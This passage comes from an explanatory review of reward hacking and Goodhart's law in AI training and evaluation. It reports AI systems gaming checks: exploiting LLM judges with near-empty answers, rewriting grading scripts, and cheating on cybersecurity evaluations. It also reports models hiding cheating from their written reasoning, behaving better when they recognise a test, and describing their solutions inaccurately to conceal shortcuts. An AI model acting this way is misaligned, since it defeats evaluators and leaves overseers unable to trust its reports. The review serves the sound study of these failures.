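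This is reasonable for narrow groups, but much less so for a broad one such as "the grid keeps running safely", which a capable agent could probably achieve in most environments. If it could reach some group in half of all environments, $p$ would be 0.5, and the bound in the example would fall from 8.5 billion bits to 17. But some outcomes that fit a broad description may be unacceptable, and a strong optimizer might find them. The size of the bound therefore depends on how well human preferences can be divided into a few broad groups, which the theorem does not settle.

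Their estimate for the coding agent is also doubtful. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of alternatives. It would take terabytes to describe an outcome in full, but by their own interpretation of the KL divergence, the estimate should count only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. That is about 10 bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe, and it would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

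Two other assumptions make the result less general. The first is that the outcomes an agent can bring about are unrelated to what people value, whereas people have spent thousands of years building a world in which many good outcomes are easy to reach. The second is that the objective stays fixed once the agent starts learning about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual correction by the designer could reduce the information needed at the start. They also note that a trained model with frozen parameters is not explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it, so whether it is safe needs further research.

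In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revise their earlier definition of catastrophe, which relied on an unrelated objective. They call this problematic because the definition then depended on what an agent with such an objective would achieve. They now compare an agent's performance with a baseline value, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences.

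They explain the idea with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a person has spent a long time building a city. Baseline value includes the city and the person's future work on it. Orthogonal value might be the value of a world with randomly placed blocks, or with nothing but air. Losing the city would be a catastrophe, but a malicious agent could build something much worse for a designer who was terrified of spiders. The definition also allows for degrees. In a smaller example, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 means losing half of what people had gained or could expect to gain.

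This is a better way to describe a catastrophe, but it is not further evidence that one will occur. Someone would still have to prove that a capable agent with a slightly wrong objective ends up near orthogonal value, and the follow-up does not. The follow-up also acknowledges that random actions could be disastrous in some environments, so an ignorant agent is not always harmless.

### When strong pressure does no harm

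Some imperfect proxies remain safe under any amount of pressure. The simplest example is a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly. Increasing $n$ in best-of-n therefore cannot reduce performance on the true goal.

Best-of-n picks the sample with the highest proxy score, so proxy errors are harmless if they leave the ranking intact. An agent that chooses between risky options by expected proxy score also needs the proxy to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 5 and 10, but proxy scores of 0, 5 and 100. The agent would give up a guaranteed 5 for a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 0. Its expected proxy score would rise from 5 to 20, while its expected true value would fall from 5 to 2.

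Pressure is also harmless when the proxy and the goal reach their maximum at the same point. Neth gives an example in which $x$ and $y$ share a budget of 5, the true goal is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Maximizing the proxy drives $x$ to zero, as the theorem predicts, but so does maximizing the true goal, because a unit of $y$ uses as much of the budget as a unit of $x$ and adds twice as much to the goal. Moving from (2, 2) to (0, 5) raises the true goal from 6 to 10.

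In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) identify four ways the true reward can change as best-of-n searches more options. They rank the options by proxy score and check whether the true reward rises or falls with rank at each end of the ranking.

| Regime | True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Effect of a larger $n$ |
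|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Helps, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Hurts from the start |

In two of the four regimes, strong pressure eventually helps. An imperfect proxy therefore does not guarantee that performance will rise and then collapse.

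Khalaf and colleagues state that these are the only possibilities for any bounded true reward. That claim is too broad, but it holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Suppose instead the bottom half of the options are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0, and the top 0.01% are worth 2. The average true reward rises from 0.49 at $n = 1$ to 0.93 at $n = 6$, drops to 0.10 at $n = 400$, then climbs to 1.26 at $n = 10{,}000$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations for one kind of heavy-tailed error, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

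### What weak pressure can reveal

In that example, someone who stopped at $n = 6$ would wrongly expect further searching to help, and someone who stopped at $n = 400$ would wrongly expect it to be ruinous.

In general, as in the pool with one exploit in 10,000, a short search almost never reaches the very top of the proxy ranking, while a long one almost always does. Two proxies can therefore perform almost identically for people who consider a few options each, even though only one stays safe under a much longer search.

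Wahi also notes that a small change from the base policy can favour a nearby exploit while a large one can be harmless, so distance from the base policy is not enough to tell whether optimization is harmful either.

A proxy that has worked well under weak pressure may therefore keep improving results, level off, or make results much worse as the pressure increases. Predicting which will happen requires other evidence, such as direct examination of the highest-scoring options, or knowledge of what the proxy leaves out and what an optimizer could gain by sacrificing those things.

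## What happens when the optimizer searches for flaws in the measure

In the pool with one exploit in 10,000, the chooser draws options at random and finds an exploit only by luck. Many optimizers do better because they use each score to decide where to look next. The closest idea in the theory is adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent exploits the proxy to serve its own goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two main ways this happens. In a cobra effect, whoever sets the proxy (the regulator) rewards an agent for raising it, and the agent finds an easy way to do so. In adversarial misalignment, which requires no reward, the agent knows which proxy the regulator will use and arranges the options beforehand so that the regulator's choice serves the agent.

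Suppose an employer hires the top 10% of applicants by interview score, which is ability plus polish. The two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A recruitment agency wants the employer to hire its friends, who make up half of all applicants. It forwards only friends with above-average polish and strangers with below-average polish, so the employer sees equal numbers of friends and strangers. But 95% of the top scorers have above-average polish, so 95% of the hires are the agency's friends.

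The employer still gets equally able people, because friendship has nothing to do with ability in this example. The agency's scheme harms the employer only if the friends are worse in some way that the score leaves out. An agent with a different aim can therefore steer a metric very effectively without doing much damage, as long as its aim doesn't conflict with the aim of whoever relies on the metric.

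### Whether training counts as an adversary

A chatbot in training fits this definition poorly, because no one involved needs to have a goal that conflicts with the developers'. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a cobra effect, the agent pursues its original goal plus the proxy. An agent with no original goal would pursue only the proxy, which the regulator chose. Most reward hacking in training would then count as extremal or causal Goodhart.

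The result can still look like an opponent's work, because training tends to move towards the reward model's errors wherever they are. That tendency matters more for predicting the damage than whether anyone intended it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the list defines regressional and extremal failure statistically but adversarial failure in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Its author later accepts the mixture as probably the best anyone can do, and keeps the adversarial category but wants to subdivide it, for example by separating rewards that are highest in the wrong place from rewards that only push the wrong way locally. In an example of the second problem, an agent learning to cross a room met many penalties and few rewards,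 so it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the episode without a penalty.

Manheim replied that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, a failure can be both adversarial, which describes who broke the proxy and why, and extremal or causal, which describes how the proxy broke. This answers much of the objection, but it also means that we can't predict how much optimization pressure a failure takes just from knowing it is adversarial.

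### How a rare exploit becomes normal behaviour

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) traced how training against a flawed proxy makes an exploit common. They trained a small chatbot on maths problems, while a second language model saw the correct answer and judged whether the chatbot's answer matched it. Some judge models also accepted worthless answers, and the researchers studied 14 kinds of such answers.

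Training can reinforce an exploit only if the chatbot produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. With 256 answers in each training step, an exploit's exposure is

$$256 \times (\text{share of answers that use it}) \times (\text{share of those the judge accepts})$$

which is the number of rewards it can expect per step at the start. In the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so always had the highest exposure. In only six of them was it also the exploit that the judge accepted most readily. A glaring flaw does no harm in a training run if the chatbot never stumbles on it.

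Once the chatbot finds an exploit by chance and earns a reward for it, training makes the exploit slightly more frequent. The chatbot then earns more rewards for it, so training reinforces it more strongly. Suppose each training step multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^p$, where $p$ is its current share of answers. The odds grow by about 1% per step when the exploit makes up 1% of answers, and by about 65% when it makes up half.

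| Share of answers that use the exploit | Training step, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 51 |
| 10% | about 94 |
| 50% | about 105 |
| 90% | about 108 |

For most of this time the exploit looks minor. If it starts at 0.1% instead, it takes roughly ten times as long to reach half of all answers. Lyu and colleagues found nearly the same relationship in their runs, where the time until an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of test answers, counting only wrong answers that the judge accepted, had risen by at least five percentage points. By then it had received between 234 and 804 rewards.

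The researchers had to plant the exploits, however. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers used any of the 14 exploits. Even a judge that accepted all 14 would have rewarded them only about eight times over a 300-step run, and no exploit took hold in the control runs. So the experiment is good evidence of how training amplifies a flaw, but not of how often a chatbot finds one unaided. Earlier training can plant exploits by accident. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a small share of cheating examples in the data led to heavy cheating under reinforcement learning, even in weak models.

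Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the chatbot had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If only one of the eight earns a reward, the algorithm reinforces that answer with a weight of about 2.5, whereas if seven earn rewards, each gets a weight of about 0.35. An exploit on a hard problem often gets the larger weight because it is the only answer that earns a reward.

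When a chatbot begins to cheat depends on the training recipe as well as the starting frequency. *SimHack* (2026) reports that chatbots with the same starting behaviour began to cheat at very different times when researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts. This is compatible with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that more exploration, which normally helps a system find better solutions, can also help it find better exploits.

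*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the same feedback mathematically for training with an automatic check. Part of the push towards wrongly accepted answers grows with their share of all accepted answers. Another part depends on whether learning to answer correctly also makes those errors more likely, and it can slow or reverse the growth. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 45% to 35% of all answers.

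### What a human gamer knows

People who game a metric generally know what it is for and risk blame if they are caught, so some of them hesitate, as some of Volkswagen's engineers did. Training has no point at which someone might hesitate, because nobody decides to cheat. The same algorithm strengthens both exploits and good answers.

Knowing what a measure is intended to reward also narrows a person's search for flaws in it. A student would not hand in a blank exam to see whether it passed, because any sensible examiner would fail it. If one examiner did pass blank exams, generations of students might never discover it. A chatbot in training can discover a flaw like this by producing a single blank answer and receiving a reward.

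This difference does not always make machine exploits more dangerous. People who cheat usually try to make the result look respectable, but training rewards a respectable appearance only if it affects the score. A machine exploit can therefore be obvious to anyone who reads the answers.

### Bad play that beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known deliberate search for such flaws targeted KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo chooses moves partly by estimating its chance of winning, a proxy for actually being in a winning position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions, and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. This is adversarial Goodhart in the strict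 sense, because the opponent has its own goal and benefits from errors in KataGo's estimates.

The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another opponent, which learned a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The opponent, trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo, won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

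It is not good at Go, and almost all of its skill lies in exploiting one flaw. *Human games*, the team's record of matches against people, shows a novice on the team beating it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Years of heavy use can therefore leave a serious flaw undiscovered, though most of these people were probably trying to improve their own play rather than looking for flaws, and had little reason to try thousands of games of terrible Go.

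People quickly learned the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in 14 of 15 games, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a strong player almost unbeatable. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion among online players, one participant reports beating a weaker setting of KataGo the same way.

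The record of how people exploit a metric can therefore change over time. A survey of KataGo's human opponents in 2021 would have found little sign of the flaw, while one two years later would have found people exploiting it almost at will. An exploit spreads like this when someone can explain it in a few sentences, but people may never be able to use one that requires millions of precise calculations.

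### Near-empty answers that AI judges accepted

The Go opponent came from a deliberate attack, but researchers found a flaw in AI judges by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot with a language model as the judge. During training, the chatbot's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, leaving only openings with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

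The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of judges, using problems from five collections and giving each judge the correct answer for comparison. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one collection | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
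|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Zhao and colleagues' repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Agreement with people, shown in the last column, does not predict these failures. GPT-4o and the repaired judge agree with people equally well, and Qwen2.5-72B is only slightly behind. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and a low rate of false acceptance, but the rate rose again in the largest models.

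These judges are old by late-2026 standards. Lyu and colleagues tested a newer one, Qwen3.6-35B, and it accepted essentially only one of their 14 kinds of worthless answer. That is a great improvement, but one kind is enough for a model to exploit during training.

### Whether the repairs held

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding 20,000 answers to its training data, each cut off after the first sentence and marked wrong. None of the ten test answers was among them, so the repair generalized at least a little.

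Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for new exploits among short answers that language models are likely to write. They used four of the five earlier collections of problems, leaving out the one on which the repaired judge had done worst. On these four, the old exploits fooled the judge on at most 0.02% of problems, but 2 to 10% of problems had at least one new exploit that worked. The higher figures exaggerate the practical danger, because each exploit replaced the whole answer and a problem counted if any exploit in a large set worked. When the researchers attached the exploits to a full but wrong solution, the repaired judge accepted none.

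They also trained a small chatbot against a different judge, Qwen3-30B, before and after repairing it. Wrongly accepted answers rose uncontrollably in five of ten runs with the unrepaired judge and in none with the repaired one. Before the repair, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. Empty answers almost disappeared afterwards, even though the repair had focused on other kinds of exploit.

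But a badly chosen repair made another judge worse. Before any repair, exploits from an unfamiliar set fooled it about 30% of the time. The rate was 4% after training on ten known exploits that covered nine kinds, and 99.9% after training on fifty, most of them from only two kinds. Known exploits fooled this last version less than 1% of the time, so anyone who had tested it only on those would have thought it nearly perfect. Each figure comes from a single training run.

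KataGo's developer started training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original attacker's win rate soon fell to almost nothing, but further training of the attacker brought it back up to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

A version of KataGo from December 2023, which had been training on known attacks for a year, lost 91% of games to a new opponent that used an unrelated trick. A version that had been through nine rounds of attack and repair lost 81%. A program with an entirely different network design lost 78%, which suggests that the flaw does not come from the design of KataGo's network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The programs learned each variation more or less separately, although a person can explain to a novice in a few minutes how to defend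 against all of them.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won only 4% when KataGo examined eight times as many positions, though another attacker still won 42% when KataGo examined far more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, but an attacker needs only one new attack to succeed.

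### Fewer flaws, or flaws that are harder to see

People who followed the Go research disagreed about how much patching would help. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared it to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. A participant in the online players' discussion was more hopeful, because every attack so far had fallen into a simple category that a program might learn, and there might be few such categories. The evidence partly supports both views. The unrelated trick against KataGo fits the balloon comparison, but the repaired judge's resistance to empty answers shows that a patch can also fix flaws its designers weren't targeting.

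Patching a measure can also make it safer while making its remaining flaws harder to notice. Suppose 6% of accepted answers are blatant exploits and another 2% are exploits that look like good work. A patch against the blatant ones removes three-quarters of the exploits, but someone who skims the answers for anything odd will now find nothing.

If training continues, the remaining 2% may grow. Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch in four runs by blocking one exploit with a rule, and another took hold each time. In three of the four runs, their exposure scores had correctly predicted which one it would be. They had planted all 14 exploits beforehand, so a replacement was always available. In a system with fewer or rarer flaws, training might end before another exploit took hold. *Countdown-Code* also describes earlier work in which a coding system first learned obvious cheats, such as rewriting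 the grading script. Under more pressure, it still cheated at a high rate, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

Training the judge and chatbot against each other to build a better judge does not necessarily solve this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from the training record alone whether the check still has flaws. The record contains the problems, the answers and the check's verdicts, and it would be the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong. In practice, developers know more than the theorem assumes. For example, they can tell that a blank page is not a proof. That knowledge helps least with the plausible errors that remain after patching. Finding those errors requires independent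 audits of whether accepted answers are correct. In the researchers' experiments, training that used such audits on only some of the answers reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones.

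## What has been measured in AI systems

Measuring how far a proxy has drifted from the true goal requires a way to score the true goal. For a chatbot, that normally means paying people to read thousands of answers. In their 2022 experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true goal. This "gold" model replaced human annotators in labeling which of two answers was better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on about 100,000 of these labels, then optimized a chatbot against one of those models as the proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer cheaply, they could track the true reward at every level of optimization pressure.

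As pressure increased, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a bigger gain from optimization, and a larger $\beta$ means the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner. The values differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to about 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

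These curves describe gradual failure. The true reward returns to its starting level only at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values) for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when $n$ is about 1,400 and is still 1.02 when $n$ is a million. Optimization would become worse than none only at about 200 billion samples, compared with about 3,000 in the invented pool with one exploit in 10,000.

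The smooth curves don't rule out a sudden collapse under stronger optimization. A search of 60,000 answers will usually miss an exploit that the base policy produces once in ten million. The gold model is also only a model, so a bad answer that both it and the proxy score highly counts as a success.

Proxy quality made a large difference to how much damage the same pressure did. Among proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, larger ones gave higher peaks and slower declines, with the fitted values changing roughly in line with the logarithm of size. Gao and colleagues also compared a chatbot of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion. The larger one gained less because it started from a higher level. Its true reward peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same, so in this setting the larger chatbot was no better at exploiting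 the proxy.

### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues measured how common the decline is. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 squares a side, and gave each a random true reward. They blended that reward with a second random one to make a series of proxies, ranging from very close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. An algorithm then optimized each proxy at increasing levels of pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results.

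That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies tested, and a set with more bad proxies would probably have given a different one. It counts any fall from the peak, however small, even one that leaves the agent better off than when it started. The result is more useful as evidence that decline is neither rare nor inevitable, even in worlds without people, language or deception.

The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and optimizing that reward means moving as far as possible in that direction while staying within the shape.

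A hypothetical robot divides up to three hours between sorting parcels ($x$ hours) and checking labels ($y$ hours). The true reward is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $x$. The robot starts with one hour of checking and no sorting.

| Stage | Hours sorting | Hours checking | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches the three-hour limit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Proxy maximized | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

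As in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the robot uses up what is spare before it sacrifices what the proxy ignores. Geometrically, its path reaches the edge of what is possible and has to bend along it, and the true reward falls in the new direction.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward rises along the first stretch of the path whenever the proxy points less than 90 degrees away from it and the agent starts in the interior of the shape. Each face the path meets forces another turn, after which the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. These later turns are more likely to lead away from the true reward, especially if the proxy was a poor match, so the risk grows with optimization pressure. A weak optimizer may stop before it reaches the first face, so observers would see only that the proxy worked. The true reward also declined less for agents that gave most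 weight to immediate rewards.

### How much data a stronger push needs

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model helped, but they could not find a simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with larger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of the gold model's choices. For each of 128 new prompts, they took up to 8,192 answers and selected the one the proxy scored highest.

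Their theory predicts that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If $K$ is small, the optimizer isn't searching hard enough to use everything the proxy has learned. If $K$ is larger than about $\log M$, there is nothing more to gain from searching harder, and the optimizer risks chasing the proxy's errors.

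More data helps very little under this formula. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of $\log M$ by only 40%. The KL divergence of best-of-n also grows logarithmically, so ten times as much data justifies roughly ten times as many samples. A company that increases its search a thousandfold without collecting more human judgments will soon search beyond the range where its reward model is reliable.

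The formula closely fitted the best true gain at each amount of data, explaining 97 to 99% of the variation when the gold model's choices were free of noise. It fitted clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to $M$ or its square root. But for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ alone fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. It puts an upper limit on the gain from optimization but doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall once the optimizer goes too far.

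### A legal chatbot that stopped answering

The proxies in these experiments were attempts to predict the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not its answer was correct.

During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model gave a properly formatted answer only 11% of the time, down from 90% before training.

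How badly a proxy fails can depend on how the researcher defines the true goal. Here, the true reward stayed nearly flat despite the large fall in accuracy because the model also gave far fewer wrong answers. Before training, it answered half of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, it answered about 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, for an average of 0.03. Training did slight harm if a wrong legal answer is as bad as a correct one is good, but it destroyed most of the model's usefulness if only correct answers matter.

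Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit on response length could also explain part or all of the fall. The model had to put its answer last and could write at most 256 tokens. Training pushed its responses up to that limit, so the final line may have been cut off. A longer limit would test this explanation, but they haven't yet tried one, and they trained the model only once. The experiment shows convincingly that optimization will make responses as long as allowed when a bad proxy rewards length, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to avoid committing itself.

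### Whether more capable systems exploit metrics more

The best-known early evidence that more capable AI systems exploit metrics more comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on flawed proxies in four simulated settings, including traffic control and a pandemic. They varied the agents' capability through factors such as network size, training length and how finely an agent could control its actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

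In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks controlled the self-driving cars to help everyone merge onto a motorway. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left the waiting drivers stuck. Some of these changes in behaviour came suddenly at a particular level of capability, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning of them.

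Recent tests of finished language models don't show the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, counting any run in which a model tried to reach its goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, each with 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
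|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear link between these rates and capability, and concludes that the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal. The data are consistent with that. With 475 runs per model, chance could easily produce a gap of three or four percentage points, so the differences among one company's models mean little. The pooled rates are 12.7% for OpenAI and about 8.5% for Anthropic, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce if the runs were independent. But five strong models from two companies cover a narrow range of capability, and a trend could exist outside it. The rates are also minimums, since the automated monitor may have missed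 some attempts.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported a more worrying result for one of the same models, GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it gives no percentage (METR 2026). METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. It considers none of these figures a reliable measure of what the model can do.

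GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst record in METR's tests and an unremarkable one in AISI's. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The task also matters, and a cheating rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, covers a wider range of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in December 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the same tests, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, 62.8%. The uncertainty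 is considerable (1.2 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but far too small to explain the 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In these tests, the strongest models were among the least likely to cheat, which is roughly the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because the models were trained differently. Pan's agents trained directly on the flawed proxy and were not taught to do anything else, so more capable agents were better at getting what the training rewarded. Gray Swan tested finished models, whose developers had tried to train them not to cheat, on tasks that the models probably had not trained on. Its results are evidence about how such models behave when they encounter a flawed score, but they don't show what would happen if a developer trained GPT-6.2 Astra against that score for a month.

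A stronger model might also cheat less simply because it can do the task honestly and has less need of a shortcut, just as a satisficer with a modest target rarely ends up with an exploit. A model that looks honest on ordinary tasks might behave differently on tasks at the edge of its ability. A fair test of how capability affects cheating would therefore give each model tasks that it finds equally hard, and none of these comparisons does that.

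Capability does seem to affect whether a shortcut succeeds. When the US standards agency NIST reviewed records from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the only models it found solving problems with answers from the internet were o3 and GPT-5, which were newer and more capable than the others. GPT-5 succeeded this way more often than o3. AISI's rates count attempts, so two models could have the same rate even if one succeeded at cheating far more often.

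It is also unclear how much developers can reduce cheating by telling models not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, models cheated on 37.1% of the tasks they appeared to pass. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more often when given an instruction against it.

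### What a low rate means when a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested for this effect in two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Each model got a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

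| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence barely affected the older model, but it cut the newer one's rate by about four-fifths. If the newer model recognised every test without being told, testers would measure 7%, while users might see a rate closer to 34%. If it recognised half of the tests, testers would measure about 20%. Even the 34% could be too low, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

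Without the extra sentence, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut much less often than Fable 5.1, so recognising tests does not fully explain its lower rate.

One sentence in one environment is limited evidence, and peralice calls the work very tentative. A sentence about measuring behaviour may hint that the task's author disapproves of shortcuts. The explicit instructions that Kouremetis tried had a similar effect, cutting cheating by about three-quarters. On this reading, Fable 5.2 is better than its predecessor at working out what people want, and would respond just as well to a hint in real work. That would still leave a problem, since most real work comes with no such hint.

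The same author first found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments of a larger benchmark, and suspected that the few flagged runs were grader errors. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions were inaccurate in ways that hid what the solutions did. Graders who rely on a model's own account can therefore undercount cheating, even if the model has not detected that it is being tested.

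Other evidence suggests that models often recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can adjust a measured rate to account for it.

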